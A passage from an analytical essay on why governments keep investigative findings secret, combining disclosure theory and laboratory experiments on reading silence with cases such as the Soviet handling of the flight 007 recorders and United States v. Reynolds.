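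Other explanations account for only part of this. Habitual military secrecy might have kept the recorders hidden, but these memoranda show that officials recommended concealment for specific reasons. Soviet diplomats argued that the Chicago Convention entitled their country, rather than ICAO, to investigate. Although the wreck lay in international waters, that argument could explain why the Soviet Union kept the recorders, but not why it denied having them.

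The later years are harder to interpret. Andropov died in February 1984, and inertia may explain much of the silence after that. Some of the officials who issued denials may also have believed them, since people who are not told of a finding can sincerely deny it. Martynov's review was top secret, but it never mentions the recorders. It records that the ministry told most people who asked that it had no additional information.

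The secret began to come out in January 1991, when the newspaper *Izvestiya* started a series by one of its editors, Andrei Illesh. A Soviet marshal told Illesh, "After all, the aircraft was found", and divers described what they had recovered. Outsiders now had good reason to think the evidence existed, but Mikhail Gorbachev's government released nothing in its remaining eleven months.

His successor, Boris Yeltsin, gave cockpit transcripts and other documents to Korean officials and American relatives in October 1992. He expressed regret that the country "did not tell the truth about what happened", according to The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Hands KAL Data to South Korea, U. S*. Korean officials complained that they had received only a transcript of the final minutes, not the recorder itself, according to The Moscow Times' *Koreans, Japanese Want More From KAL Data*. Seoul then received the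 recorders' armoured containers and a copy of the voice tape. On 18 December, ICAO's Council decided to complete its old inquiry and asked for the original tapes. Russian representatives handed them to ICAO in Paris on 8 January 1993.

Once everyone knew that the tapes existed, each partial release led to demands for the rest, as the unraveling argument predicts. But the change of government probably mattered more than the change in *p*, since Illesh's articles alone had not moved Gorbachev. Yeltsin had no part in the original decision to defend, and he could earn goodwill by reversing it. The White House praised his "courageous effort" (Fitzwater, 1992, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Russian Action To Resolve Questions*).

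The completed inquiry found no evidence that the crew knew they were off course, and ICAO concluded that they never knew about the fighter. But some of the evidence favored Moscow. According to ICAO's *Summary of Findings and Conclusions*, the Soviet ground controllers assumed that their target was an RC-135, an American reconnaissance aircraft, which undercut Reagan's charge that they had knowingly destroyed an airliner. Moscow had also withheld recordings of Soviet military communications that supported this finding. In the same recordings, officers discussed the plane's navigation lights, which Soviet statements had said were off.

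### Whether to find out

The Soviet leaders sent divers to look for evidence that they could hide if they disliked it. Being able to hide the evidence makes investigating more attractive. Suppose the five grades are again equally likely and the public believes that a government hasn't investigated, so its estimate is 3. If the government investigates secretly, publishes a 4 or a 5 and hides anything lower, the public's estimate will average 3.6, so an inquiry that costs little is clearly worthwhile.

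*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) applies this reasoning to a seller who can test a product without buyers knowing. Buyers realise that the seller has every reason to test, so they treat silence as a bad result, and the seller ends up testing and disclosing everything. A law requiring sellers to disclose their test results can discourage testing, because a seller who can't hide a bad result risks lowering the buyers' opinion by testing. A government under such a law would expect an average estimate of 3 whether it investigated or not, so a small cost or a dislike of risk would be enough to stop it from investigating, and the public would learn less than it did without the law.

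Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, assumes that sellers must pay to investigate, and that buyers can't see how much each seller would have to pay. Buyers then can't tell whether a silent seller is withholding a finding or found it too expensive to investigate. In the uniform example, where outsiders assume that half of governments have investigated (*p* = 0.5), the estimate after silence is 0.41, and the chance to publish a finding above that estimate is worth 0.17 to a government that investigates. If half of governments could investigate for less than 0.17, half will investigate, as outsiders assumed.

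Some of that effort is wasted. Outsiders are right on average, so when governments that investigate look better, those that don't look worse. Shavell concludes that sellers who can hide bad results have too strong an incentive to acquire information. If they must disclose what they learn, they investigate when the answer is useful enough to justify the cost. A government, for example, might investigate a crash when the findings would help prevent another.

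In these models, outsiders can't see whether anyone has investigated. But ministers usually announce a formal inquiry, so the public can see when they have declined to hold one. The public can infer nothing about the event from that refusal if ministers know no more than it does, but may infer a good deal if they have read the first reports from the scene.

British evidence suggests that ministers consider the political risk. Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2010), in *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, used data from the United Kingdom to model when politicians appoint an inquiry after a crisis. Their decisions depended on short-term blame avoidance, media attention and the government's popularity. A later chapter, *Blame Avoidance and Crisis Inquiries*, reports that how people attribute blame helps predict whether an inquiry follows. These findings don't show that ministers feared a particular conclusion,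 since an inquiry is also slow and keeps a story in the news. Appointing one may even help them. Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2006), in *If They Get It Right*, describes arguments that both the appointment and the report can shift responsibility to the minister's benefit.

Governments can also choose a body with weaker powers to investigate. The Israel Democracy Institute, a research organisation, criticised a government plan to examine the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 through an ad hoc body instead of a state commission of inquiry. Ministers argued that much of the public would distrust a commission chosen by the president of the Supreme Court. The US State Department ended the NTSB's inquiry into flight 007 on the ground that a shootdown is not an accident. The case went to ICAO, which, unlike the NTSB, can't compel anyone to produce evidence. The legal reason was respectable, but the change left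 no investigator with the power to demand American military records.

### Taking risks because failure can stay hidden

Being able to stay silent can also change what governments do before there is anything to investigate. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies an agent who chooses a project in private and may later get evidence of how it turned out. One of the paper's applications is a politician facing re-election.

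Their numerical example has two projects, which could be two ways of freeing hostages. Secret negotiation produces a result worth 4 for certain. A secret raid produces 6 or 0 with equal chances, for an average of 3. The government cares only about voters' estimate of the result and has a 40 per cent chance of getting evidence before they judge it. If voters expect negotiation, they read silence as a 4. The government can then switch to the raid, publish any evidence of a 6 and hide any evidence of a 0, which raises voters' average estimate to 4.4. Voters therefore can't go on expecting negotiation.

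Once voters expect a raid, their estimate after silence is 2.25. Going back to negotiation would then give the government an average of 2.95, less than the 3 it gets from the raid. It therefore ends up with the worse policy and gains nothing from controlling the evidence. If it could commit in advance to publishing any evidence it obtained, it would choose negotiation and get 4.

In this example the government gets three-quarters of its best possible payoff. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that the equilibrium payoff never falls below half of the best possible one, but can come arbitrarily close to half. If an opponent is more likely than the government to obtain proof of the result, the government becomes too cautious, because the opponent will publish failures and withhold successes. When the two are equally likely to obtain proof, these incentives cancel out and the government chooses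 the policy with the best average result.

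## How people actually read silence

Unraveling requires an audience that reads silence sceptically, assuming that the government is hiding whatever would be worst for it. It is hard to test whether people do this outside a laboratory, because researchers seldom know what a silent government has found. In a laboratory, they know the hidden fact and can measure how far people's guesses are from it.

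### A number from 1 to 5

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment very close to the five-grade example. A sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to a receiver or stays silent. The receiver then tries to guess the number accurately, while the sender wants the guess to be high. If unraveling were complete, senders would hide only a 1.

In practice, senders showed the high numbers and hid the low ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence. Jin and colleagues also asked participants what they expected the other side to do. The senders' forecasts of the receivers' guesses were right on average, and how much they hid depended closely on those forecasts. So senders hid low numbers because they correctly expected receivers to guess too high, not because they misunderstood the game.

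The receivers made this mistake when they had no repeated feedback, which suggests that people can learn to distrust silence if they keep finding out what it concealed. Governments' audiences rarely get such feedback. Anyone who misread Moscow's silence about the recorders from flight 007 had to wait more than seven years for the first correction.

A government's inquiry usually covers several questions, such as why a ship sank and whether the rescue came too late. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment in which senders had one or two attributes to disclose. When they had two, senders disclosed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to be suspicious of anything missing, especially if only one of the two was disclosed. But receivers did not become more sceptical. A government that answers one question and avoids the other may therefore expect more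 suspicion than it would meet.

### Unwelcome conclusions

In these games the receiver's only stake is in guessing the number correctly, but people also care whether their own navy was negligent or their own party covered something up. *Motivated Skepticism* (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2022) tested whether preferences about the answer affect how people read a vague message.

The 464 participants, mostly students in Berlin, first took an intelligence test of 15 visual puzzles. Half then became senders and half receivers, and each played ten rounds without feedback. The hidden number was a rank from 1 (best) to 5. For some receivers it was their own rank on the test among five people, and for others a rank with no meaning. The sender could name any run of consecutive ranks that included the true one, such as "1, 2 or 3".

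The experiment also varied which guesses earned the sender more. If the sender earned more when the receiver guessed a good rank, the sceptical reading of "1, 2 or 3" was 3, because a sender who could have proved a better rank would have done so. That reading was unwelcome to a receiver whose own test result was being ranked. If the sender earned more when the receiver guessed a bad rank, the sceptical reading was 1, which was flattering to that receiver.

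Hagenbach and Saucet scored each guess from 0 to 1, where 1 is the sceptical reading and 0.5 is the middle of the range. When the sceptical reading meant a poor rank, receivers averaged about 0.58 if the rank was meaningless and 0.47, slightly below the middle, if it measured their intelligence. Their scepticism fell further when the sceptical reading implied that they had come fourth or fifth. When the sceptical reading meant a good rank, they averaged 0.64 if the rank was meaningless and 0.69 if it measured their intelligence, a difference that could easily be chance. Hagenbach and Saucet suggest that receivers had already reached the limit of their reasoning.

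In their model of this behaviour, the reader starts from the sceptical reading and adds α/2, where α measures how much the reader values a comforting belief, but never goes beyond the most comforting possibility the message allows. In the five-grade example, a supporter of the government with an α of 2 would treat a grade that should be read as 1 as a 2.

If party loyalty works like pride in a test score, a government's supporters should be the least likely to conclude from its silence that the findings are unfavourable. Its opponents would draw that conclusion easily, but the Berlin results give no reason to expect them to be more sceptical than a neutral reader. This is an extrapolation, since nobody in the experiment was judging a government.

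### Evidence chosen from a larger pile

A government with thousands of documents about an event will probably publish a selection of them rather than nothing. The government in Milgrom's model did this when it ran ten tests and reported the best three. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) compared how people read silence with how they read selected evidence in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*.

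The 414 participants were students at Columbia and New York University. A computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. In the red urn, 45 per cent of the balls were marked A and 10 per cent were marked D, and in the yellow urn the shares were reversed. The sender saw the colour of the urn and some balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver one ball in some sessions and up to three in others. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red, and the sender earned more the higher the estimate was.

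When senders had no more balls than they could show, they showed only about two-thirds of them. When they had 10 or 50 to choose from, they filled at least 95 per cent of the available places, mostly with their best letters.

Receivers who saw nothing overestimated the chance of a red urn by 10 points out of 100 in the one-ball game and by 15 in the three-ball game. Their errors after selected evidence were similar, between 5 and 12 points. They did better when they saw every ball the sender had, guessing 5 points too high with one ball and 3 too low with three. Overall, selected evidence misled receivers more than silence did because they saw it far more often.

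Receivers trusted an A too much when the sender had many balls to choose from. If the sender has only one ball and shows an A, the chance of a red urn is 45/(45 + 10), or 82 per cent, which was also the receivers' average guess. With 50 balls, even a yellow urn produces at least one A about 199 times in 200. If senders always show their best ball, an A is therefore almost worthless as evidence, and the guess should be close to 50 per cent. Receivers lowered their guess only to 64 per cent. Across the treatments with more balls than places, they made between 64 and 80 per cent of the correction warranted by the senders' behaviour.

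The right guess was a little above 50 because some senders would not mislead. When the urn was yellow, these senders withheld their best letters and often showed their worst. They made up 17 per cent of senders in the game with 50 balls and three places, and they earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for the most strategic group. Civil servants who refuse to approve a true but misleading summary would be doing much the same thing.

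### Secret and redacted documents

People already have ideas about why governments keep secrets, and those ideas can make them more trusting or more suspicious when a government is silent. Participants in a laboratory experiment have no history with the stranger who sends them a blank message.

People often assume that secret information must be good. In the first of three experiments in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, by Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), participants gave more weight to secret information than to public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In the second, they judged documents from the US State Department and the National Security Council to be of higher quality when the documents were supposedly secret. The documents were two real policy papers from 1995 about whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between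 other countries, the researchers explain in their New York Times article, *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* They add that people think a national security decision is wiser when it rests on information labelled secret.

These participants could read the documents, whereas the public can't read a withheld finding. Still, the result suggests why a minister might gain by saying the evidence is classified. Listeners who associate secrecy with quality may assume the evidence is good without having seen it.

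Anonymous briefings may have a similar effect. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) used two survey experiments on nationally representative samples to study how people react when unnamed officials reveal part of a foreign policy secret. Its author argues that such briefings can raise support for military force because people take them as a sign that the policy is working. A government could withhold its report on a disputed air strike, brief reporters anonymously, and leave the public with a better impression than the report would have given.

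Visible gaps in a document seem to have the opposite effect. In *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2016) ran two preregistered experiments using government documents related to a well-known conspiracy theory, and found that blacking out passages can make the documents less effective at reducing belief in the theory. Nyhan (2016) applies these results to the "28 pages", a section that the US government withheld from a congressional report on the attacks of 11 September 2001. The decision fed claims that Washington was hiding Saudi complicity. Nyhan argues that withholding information can create the appearance of a cover-up even when there isn't one.

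People may be too trusting of silence in the laboratory and too suspicious of redacted documents because suspicion is easier when somebody has already supplied a story. Laboratory receivers have to work out for themselves what silence implies, while readers who know a conspiracy theory can imagine that the redacted passages contain its missing proof. This would fit the reaction to Flight 007, when many Americans suspected their own government of hiding something but few suspected Moscow. None of these experiments tests the explanation directly.

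Political allegiance also affects how people read silence. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Forbidden knowledge claims polarize beliefs and critical thinking across political lines*, describes research by Victoria Parker and colleagues on claims that information had been censored, for example about the risks of vaccines. The research, which included a study of 1,000 people balanced between liberals and conservatives, found that such claims polarised the two groups. An average for the whole public can therefore hide two different readings of the same refusal to publish. Most research on secrecy and redaction concerns the United States, so it is a poor guide to how people in Russia or China read official silence.

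### How many naive readers it takes

Farina and colleagues show that a single assumption can explain the errors in their experiment, namely that some receivers reason correctly while others are naive. Naive receivers take selected evidence at face value and learn nothing from silence.

The same assumption can be added to the original five-grade example, where all grades are equally likely and everyone knows that a finding exists. When the government is silent, naive readers keep their estimate at 3, and sophisticated readers use the average of the grades that governments hide. The government cares about the average estimate across all readers. If 60 per cent of readers are naive and governments hide a 1 or a 2, the sophisticated readers' estimate is 1.5 and the overall average is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5, or 2.4. A government with a 2 therefore gains by staying silent, while one with a 3 does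 better to publish.

| Share of naive readers | Grades that stay hidden | Average estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 1, or both 1 and 2 | 1.8 or 2.1 |
| 60% | 1 and 2 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 1 and 2 | 2.85 |

Even a few naive readers are enough to keep the worst finding hidden. The second-worst finding is certain to stay hidden once naive readers make up more than half the audience. When they make up between a third and a half, the outcome depends on what sophisticated readers expect. If sophisticated readers expect a government to publish the second-worst finding, they take silence to mean the worst one, so the government does better by publishing. If they expect it to hide the second-worst finding, they judge silence less harshly, and the government does better by staying silent.

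The government always publishes a grade of 3 or better, because naive readers never assume that a silent government's grade is above the average of 3. But if the public starts out 90 per cent sure that the grade is a 5, naive readers still expect 4.75 after a silence. If 80 per cent of readers are naive, the average estimate is then 4.3, even if all the others assume 2.5, the average of grades 1 to 4, so the government can hide a 4.

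Naive readers also leave sophisticated ones with less information. When 60 per cent of the audience is naive, an expert who reasons perfectly knows that a silent government has a 1 or a 2 but can't tell which.

Some readers matter more to a government than others, so the percentages are best understood as shares of influence. A government worried mainly about a foreign adversary may have hardly any naive readers in its audience, while one facing an election may have a great many. If a government only has to satisfy a majority of voters, the larger group's estimate is the only one that counts. That estimate is 3 when 60 per cent of voters are naive. When only 40 per cent are naive, the sceptics are the majority, and staying silent gives a government no protection.

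### Professional sceptics

Students playing for small sums may be a poor stand-in for journalists, opposition parties and foreign intelligence services, whose work includes suspecting governments. Some laboratory evidence supports this objection. Jin and colleagues found the lack of scepticism among people without repeated feedback, and professionals have more experience. In the Berlin experiment, more able receivers were also more sceptical, scoring about 0.02 higher on scepticism for each additional puzzle they solved. Five more puzzles would roughly offset the drop that Hagenbach and Saucet found when the conclusion was unwelcome.

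But the students in New York kept making errors even with experience. After every round, Farina and colleagues showed them the colour of the urn and all the balls the sender had seen, yet the errors reported above come from the last 15 of 30 rounds. A journalist who guesses why a government has withheld a crash report gets much worse feedback and may never learn the answer.

Professionals also have their own reasons for what they say. An opposition party gains by announcing the worst reading of a silence whatever the finding is, so voters learn little from it. An intelligence service has a stronger interest in being right, but it reports to its own government, not to the public. Journalists are probably the most useful of the three, if people believe them. If they persuade half of the naive readers in an audience that is 60 per cent naive, the naive share falls to 30 per cent, and a government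 whose finding is a 2 has to publish, though one with a 1 still stays silent.

The objection is strongest when the professionals are the audience that matters, as when a rival state is deciding how to respond to a sinking. Even then, they have to know there is something to be sceptical about, and Western governments did not know this about the flight 007 recorders.

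## Findings that would expose secret sources

If a government would lose something it values by publishing a finding, even people who know the finding exists and reason perfectly about silence can't treat its silence as a confession. After a disputed event, what it would lose is often a secret source, such as an informer, a tapped phone line or a camera the other side doesn't know about. Carnegie and Carson recount that when Germany released drone photographs during the wars in Yugoslavia, the release alerted Serbian leaders, who could then go back to the mass graves and scatter the evidence.

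### The price of publishing

Robert Verrecchia added a cost of this kind to the unraveling argument in 1983, again with company managers in mind. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of slides from Stanford University, gives a short derivation. Everyone knows that the government has a finding, *x*. Publishing it costs a fixed amount, *c*, measured in the same units as the public's estimate. A government that publishes ends up with *x* − *c*, and a silent one gets whatever the public assumes about silent governments. At the disclosure threshold, *T*, the two are equal. The public's assumption is correct on average, so it must match the average finding that governments hide:

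*T* − *c* = the average of all findings below *T*

If every finding between 0 and 1 is equally likely, that average is *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*. With a cost of 0.15, governments hide every finding below 0.30, and the public's estimate after silence is 0.15. A government with a finding of 0.25 would like the public to know it, but publishing would raise the estimate by only 0.10, which is less than the cost, so the government stays silent.

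| Cost of publishing (*c*) | Findings kept secret | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Below 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | Below 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | Below 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 or more | All | 0.50 |

Silence becomes less incriminating as the harm from exposing sources rises, because governments with better findings start to withhold them too. In this example, half of the silent governments have a better finding than the public assumes. That can't happen in Dye's model, where every government that hides a finding has a worse one than the public assumes.

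President Eisenhower seems to have been in this position before the 1960 election. Many Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Photographs from U-2 spy planes showed there was no gap, and publishing them would have answered Eisenhower's critics. Carnegie and Carson write in Good Authority that he chose not to reveal the photographs and let the anxiety continue.

Governments would do better on average if they could promise never to publish. What governments with good findings gain by publishing, the rest lose, and every government that publishes also loses *c* by exposing its sources. When *c* is 0.15, 70 per cent of governments publish, and the average government ends up with 0.395, compared with 0.5 if none published. But a government with a finding of 0.9 won't want to keep such a promise once it sees the finding. A blanket rule against discussing intelligence could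 prevent the average loss if officials kept to it.

Smith mentions a common criticism of the model, that it shouldn't treat every finding as equally harmful to publish. The evidence that clears a government may well come from its most valuable source. Suppose, in the five-grade example of the sinking, only an agent inside the attacker's navy could establish a 5, and the government would never risk exposing that agent. Publishing any other grade would do no harm. Governments with a 3 or a 4 publish, while those with a 1, a 2 or a 5 stay silent, and the public's estimate after silence is 2.67. A government with a damning finding benefits because the public can't rule out that it has an excellent one.

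### Proof that a state would rather not show

Carnegie and Carson examine states that have proof that another state has broken international rules. Publishing the proof brings what they call "incrimination benefits", such as support for sanctions. It also brings "adaptation costs" if the target or anyone else changes its behaviour to avoid being caught again. A state faces a "disclosure dilemma" only when it expects both. If the target already knows that a satellite is watching it, or can't afford to move its nuclear programme underground, the adaptation costs are low.

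In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. Carnegie and Carson write that American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries stop or punish Pakistan, but kept the information secret. Carnegie and Carson attribute this to the dilemma between disclosing intelligence and protecting its sources, although a wish to avoid a public quarrel with Pakistan could also explain it.

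President Kennedy made the opposite choice in 1962 when he published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. The photographs won him support at home and abroad, and showed that Moscow had broken its word. A CIA memorandum the following March complained that the Soviets would now "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". The agency's director also circulated a damage assessment concluding that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. Intelligence agencies have an interest in emphasising such damage, but these documents were internal, so they weren't written to excuse a refusal to publish.

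### Summaries and black ink

A government can try to reduce *c*, the harm from disclosure, by publishing a summary or blacking out the passages that would identify a source. If *c* falls from 0.15 to 0.05, the threshold in the uniform example falls from 0.30 to 0.10. But this assumes that the cuts don't make the rest harder to believe or use. In Carnegie and Carson's examples, peacekeepers who learn only that somebody has broken a ceasefire have too little detail to confirm it, and a prosecutor can't indict anyone based on a conclusion alone.

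Governments can face doubt whether or not they release evidence for an accusation. In 2019, the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia had carried out nuclear tests that produced an explosive yield, but it offered no evidence, and Moscow dismissed the claim as a "crude provocation". That same year, the US military released a video as evidence against Iran. It appeared to show an Iranian vessel removing an unexploded mine from an oil tanker, but some American allies questioned what it showed.

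The government also decides what to cut, and readers can't tell which of the cut passages were sensitive. Suppose a report has 40 favourable passages and 40 unfavourable ones, and a quarter of each would expose a source. If officials cut only the sensitive passages, half of the cuts are unfavourable. If they also cut everything that embarrasses them, they remove all 40 unfavourable passages and 10 favourable ones, so 80 per cent of the cuts are unfavourable. Readers who suspect the second practice will also distrust officials who follow the first. Nyhan and colleagues found distrust of redacted documents in experiments, and that distrust may therefore be partly justified.

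Officials can select whole documents in the same way. In the 1980s the Reagan administration published some aerial photographs of Soviet military sites in Latin America, without saying where or how it had taken them. Democrats accused it of declassifying them selectively for political purposes.

### Confidential sharing with international bodies

A government can show its evidence only to close allies, and may use that access as a bargaining tool, but those allies may not be the countries it needs to persuade. Carnegie and Carson's example is the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. American leaders might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but still need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

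Carnegie and Carson propose that an international body receive the evidence in confidence, check it and publish only its conclusions. This avoids most of the harm of publishing the evidence, and the body's conclusions are more believable than the accuser's because it usually has less at stake. The body needs secure storage, a short list of staff with access and penalties for leaks. By Carnegie and Carson's count, almost half of international organisations have some procedure for handling confidential material.

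The protection doesn't have to be perfect. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expect a few governments known for cyber-espionage to have access to some of his organisation's systems. The member states still use those systems, which keep the material from almost everyone else.

The IAEA came to need this kind of help after the Gulf War, when it emerged that Iraq had hidden a huge nuclear weapons programme from its inspectors. The agency then put more effort into finding secret activities and less into checking the sites that governments had declared (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) explains that this requires cooperation because intelligence services are better at picking up the first signs of a hidden site, while inspectors can visit it and are more widely trusted to report what they find.

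Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested their argument with new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and an analysis of every case of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency protected intelligence better, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The results fit the theory, but the reforms were not randomly assigned. If they grew out of the alarm about Iraq, governments might have shared more even without them. The number of suspected facilities could also have fallen because some states had become better at hiding them.

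*War Crimes* (Carnegie and Carson 2020) uses archives and interviews to study what American intelligence reached the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. The United States helped fund the Yugoslav tribunal but withheld evidence linking top leaders to atrocities until confidentiality procedures were in place. At both tribunals, such protections led it to share considerable intelligence only when it had a political interest in the prosecution. The disclosure dilemma implies this result, since reducing the risk to sources makes no difference to a government that gains nothing by sharing.

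It also leads to the main objection to confidential channels, which Carnegie and Carson raise themselves. States with good intelligence can choose when to share it, and so influence whom an international body investigates. Suppose ten states are breaking a treaty, and one powerful government has proof against six of them, three of which are its friends. If it reports only the other three, the inspectors may reach three correct conclusions and still give a false picture of who breaks the rules. Outsiders can't easily correct that picture, because the evidence is confidential and they don't know what the government held back.

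### Acting on a secret

A government can also expose a source by acting on what it learns. *Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang, 2024) uses an example from *The Imitation Game*, a film about British codebreakers in the Second World War. The codebreakers learn that German submarines are about to attack a convoy, but Alan Turing argues against warning it, because the Germans would realise that the British had broken their cipher.

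In Wang's model, a government repeatedly tries to anticipate a rival's moves. The government secretly knows every move, but the rival thinks it is guessing and keeps a running estimate of how often the government guesses right. Suppose the estimate starts at one in four, as if the rival had already seen one success and three failures. The rival will cut off contact once the estimate rises above one half. Two successes bring it to three in six, which is still within the limit. A third would raise it to four in seven, so the rival would cut off contact and the government would lose its advantage for good.

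The government can take that third success, which is worth 1, or fail on purpose and then succeed in each of the next two rounds. If each round of delay multiplies the value of a success by *d*, a number below 1, the second plan is worth *d* + *d*², which is more than 1 when *d* is above about 0.62. A government that is patient enough will keep failing on purpose from time to time and never use up its source.

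Wang admits that the rival in this model is too passive, since a real one might notice the regular pattern of failures. But the model helps to explain an awkward kind of finding. An inquiry into an attack may discover that officials had a warning and did nothing, to protect the source. Publishing that finding would expose the source and embarrass the officials, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was kept secret to protect the source or to spare the officials.

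### A reason that nobody can check

Officials usually say they are protecting "sources and methods". Critics object that outsiders can't check this claim, so a government can make it about any finding it dislikes.

Dye's model can show how much this excuse helps a government hide unflattering findings. Suppose some findings depend on a source that the government would never expose, while others can be published without harm, and outsiders can't tell which kind a silent government has. If sources are equally common behind good and bad findings, governments with a source to protect affect the public's estimate exactly as governments without a finding did, so the earlier numbers apply. The excuse is less believable when fewer findings depend on such a source. If half of them do, 29 per cent of silent governments have no source to protect and are only hiding an unflattering finding. If one in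 ten does, the share is 68 per cent.

What a government withholds can help show whether publication would do real harm. If it would, the government also withholds findings in its own favor, as seems to have happened with the U-2 photographs, whereas a government that only wants to avoid embarrassment withholds just the unfavorable ones. Outsiders usually can't compare the two kinds of findings until archives open, so they can't yet use this test on China's "national security" ground for withholding its report on flight 5735. A quicker check is to let someone independent read the document in private, and in 1953 the US Supreme Court considered whether a judge should do so.

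### The accident report in *United States v. Reynolds*

An American B-29 bomber crashed at Waycross, Georgia, on 6 October 1948, after an engine caught fire during a flight to test secret electronic equipment. Six of the nine crew and three of the four civilian observers died. The widows of the three civilians sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the surviving crew.

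The Air Force first cited its own regulations in refusing to release the report, and the judge rejected that argument. The secretary of the Air Force then wrote that releasing the report would not be in the public interest, and later filed a formal claim of privilege, stating that the plane had been on a secret mission. The Air Force's chief lawyer added in an affidavit that releasing it would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. He offered to let the widows question the three surviving crew members about anything that wasn't classified.

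The judge ordered the government to let him read the report and decide for himself. When it refused, he treated the Air Force's negligence as proven and awarded the widows $225,000. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Under its test, the government may withhold evidence if there is a "reasonable danger" that producing it would expose military secrets that should stay hidden. The more the other side needs the evidence, the further a judge should probe the claim. But if the circumstances make the danger clear enough, a judge should not insist on seeing the document, even alone in chambers. The justices thought the widows' need was weak because they could have questioned the crew, and upheld the government's claim without reading the report. The widows settled for $170,000.

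In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father had died in the crash, learned online that the government had declassified its accident reports, and she ordered this one. According to *1948 Georgia USAF Boeing B-29 crash*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, the investigators thought that a broken exhaust part had probably started the fire and that failure to follow technical orders might have made it worse. The report also gave a few details of the mission, including the name of the 3150th Electronics Squadron and its projects' need for aircraft that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or above. It didn't describe the secret equipment in any detail.

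The families concluded that the Air Force had lied to hide its negligence and to establish a legal privilege for military secrets. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press also held that the report proved the affidavits false. The Department of Justice disagreed. In its brief in *Herring v. United States*, it argued that the claim of privilege had covered the bomber as well as the equipment, and that the B-29's faults and their remedies were themselves sensitive. It added that even scattered details might have led an enemy to Banshee, a project to develop a pilotless guided missile.

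The Supreme Court refused to reopen the case in 2003, and a district court dismissed the families' new lawsuit the following year. The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Herring v. United States* (2005), largely because of how the judges read the word "its" in the secretary's warning against disclosing the plane's mission "or information concerning its operation or performance". The families said that "its" referred to the secret equipment, but the judges thought it more naturally meant the plane, as the widows' own lawyers had read it in the 1950s. Since the sentence had a reasonable truthful meaning, the families couldn't prove perjury, and without perjury their claim of fraud failed.

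The judges expressly avoided deciding whether the report's details about the mission and equipment were sensitive, so that ruling doesn't establish that the report contained anything worth hiding. They did remark that it would be almost impossible to know what would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier.

Some of the evidence favours the families. The Air Force cited military secrets only after its first argument had failed. It could have blacked out the squadron's number and mission details and still told the widows about the exhaust. The Justice Department also acknowledged that it knew of no sign that earlier B-29 engine fires were classified at the time of the trial.

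But a wish to escape blame doesn't explain everything the Air Force did. By refusing to show the report to the judge, it lost the case on negligence, which was what it was supposedly trying to hide. That would have been a strange choice unless it expected to win on appeal or was defending more than this one report. The Justice Department's brief suggests a third explanation. The Air Force may simply have wanted to keep all its accident reports confidential, and used military secrecy as an extra argument in a case where it was at least plausible. The government's main argument in the 1950s was that officials could withhold any document in the public interest, and it stressed that airmen would speak less freely to investigators if their statements might become public.

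The Supreme Court upheld the privilege again in 2022, in the case of Abu Zubaydah, a Guantánamo detainee who wanted evidence about his treatment at a secret CIA prison. The majority held that the privilege applied to information that could confirm or deny that the CIA had a site in Poland. Howe reports that Justices Neil Gorsuch and Sonia Sotomayor dissented and accused the government of trying to avoid embarrassment. Gorsuch pointed out that official reports, books and films had already covered the events. According to Law & Crime, he cited *Reynolds* as a warning against taking such claims "at face value".

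## Findings that would force a response or harm a partner

A government that publishes a finding may have to act on it, whereas when a company publishes its accounts, it is investors who act. If a government's inquiry concludes that another state sank a ship, voters will expect retaliation or sanctions, and prosecutors may have to bring charges. Publication can also damage a relationship the government depends on. For example, Germany might have harmed its relations with China by publishing its intelligence assessment that COVID-19 probably came from a Chinese laboratory.

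In the earlier table of payoffs for a sinking, the government loses 3 if the public believes a stronger neighbour attacked. That loss comes from what the government would have to do next. Suppose it would lose 5 by retaliating, mostly through the risk of war, and 3 by openly doing nothing, through lost support. After publishing its findings, it would do nothing and lose 3. If voters were angrier and it would lose 7 by doing nothing, it would retaliate and lose 5, so an accurate report would have started a conflict that the government didn't want.

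Silence can protect such a government even when the public guesses correctly. Investors who are 80 per cent sure that a company is hiding a loss will already have marked down its shares. Voters who are 80 per cent sure of an attack may think less of the government, perhaps lowering its payoff by 1, but ministers can still reply that nobody has established who did it. Unraveling makes the public more suspicious, but that may not be enough to force a response.

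### Private knowledge and common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit. Almost everyone who matters can know a secret finding without it being common knowledge.

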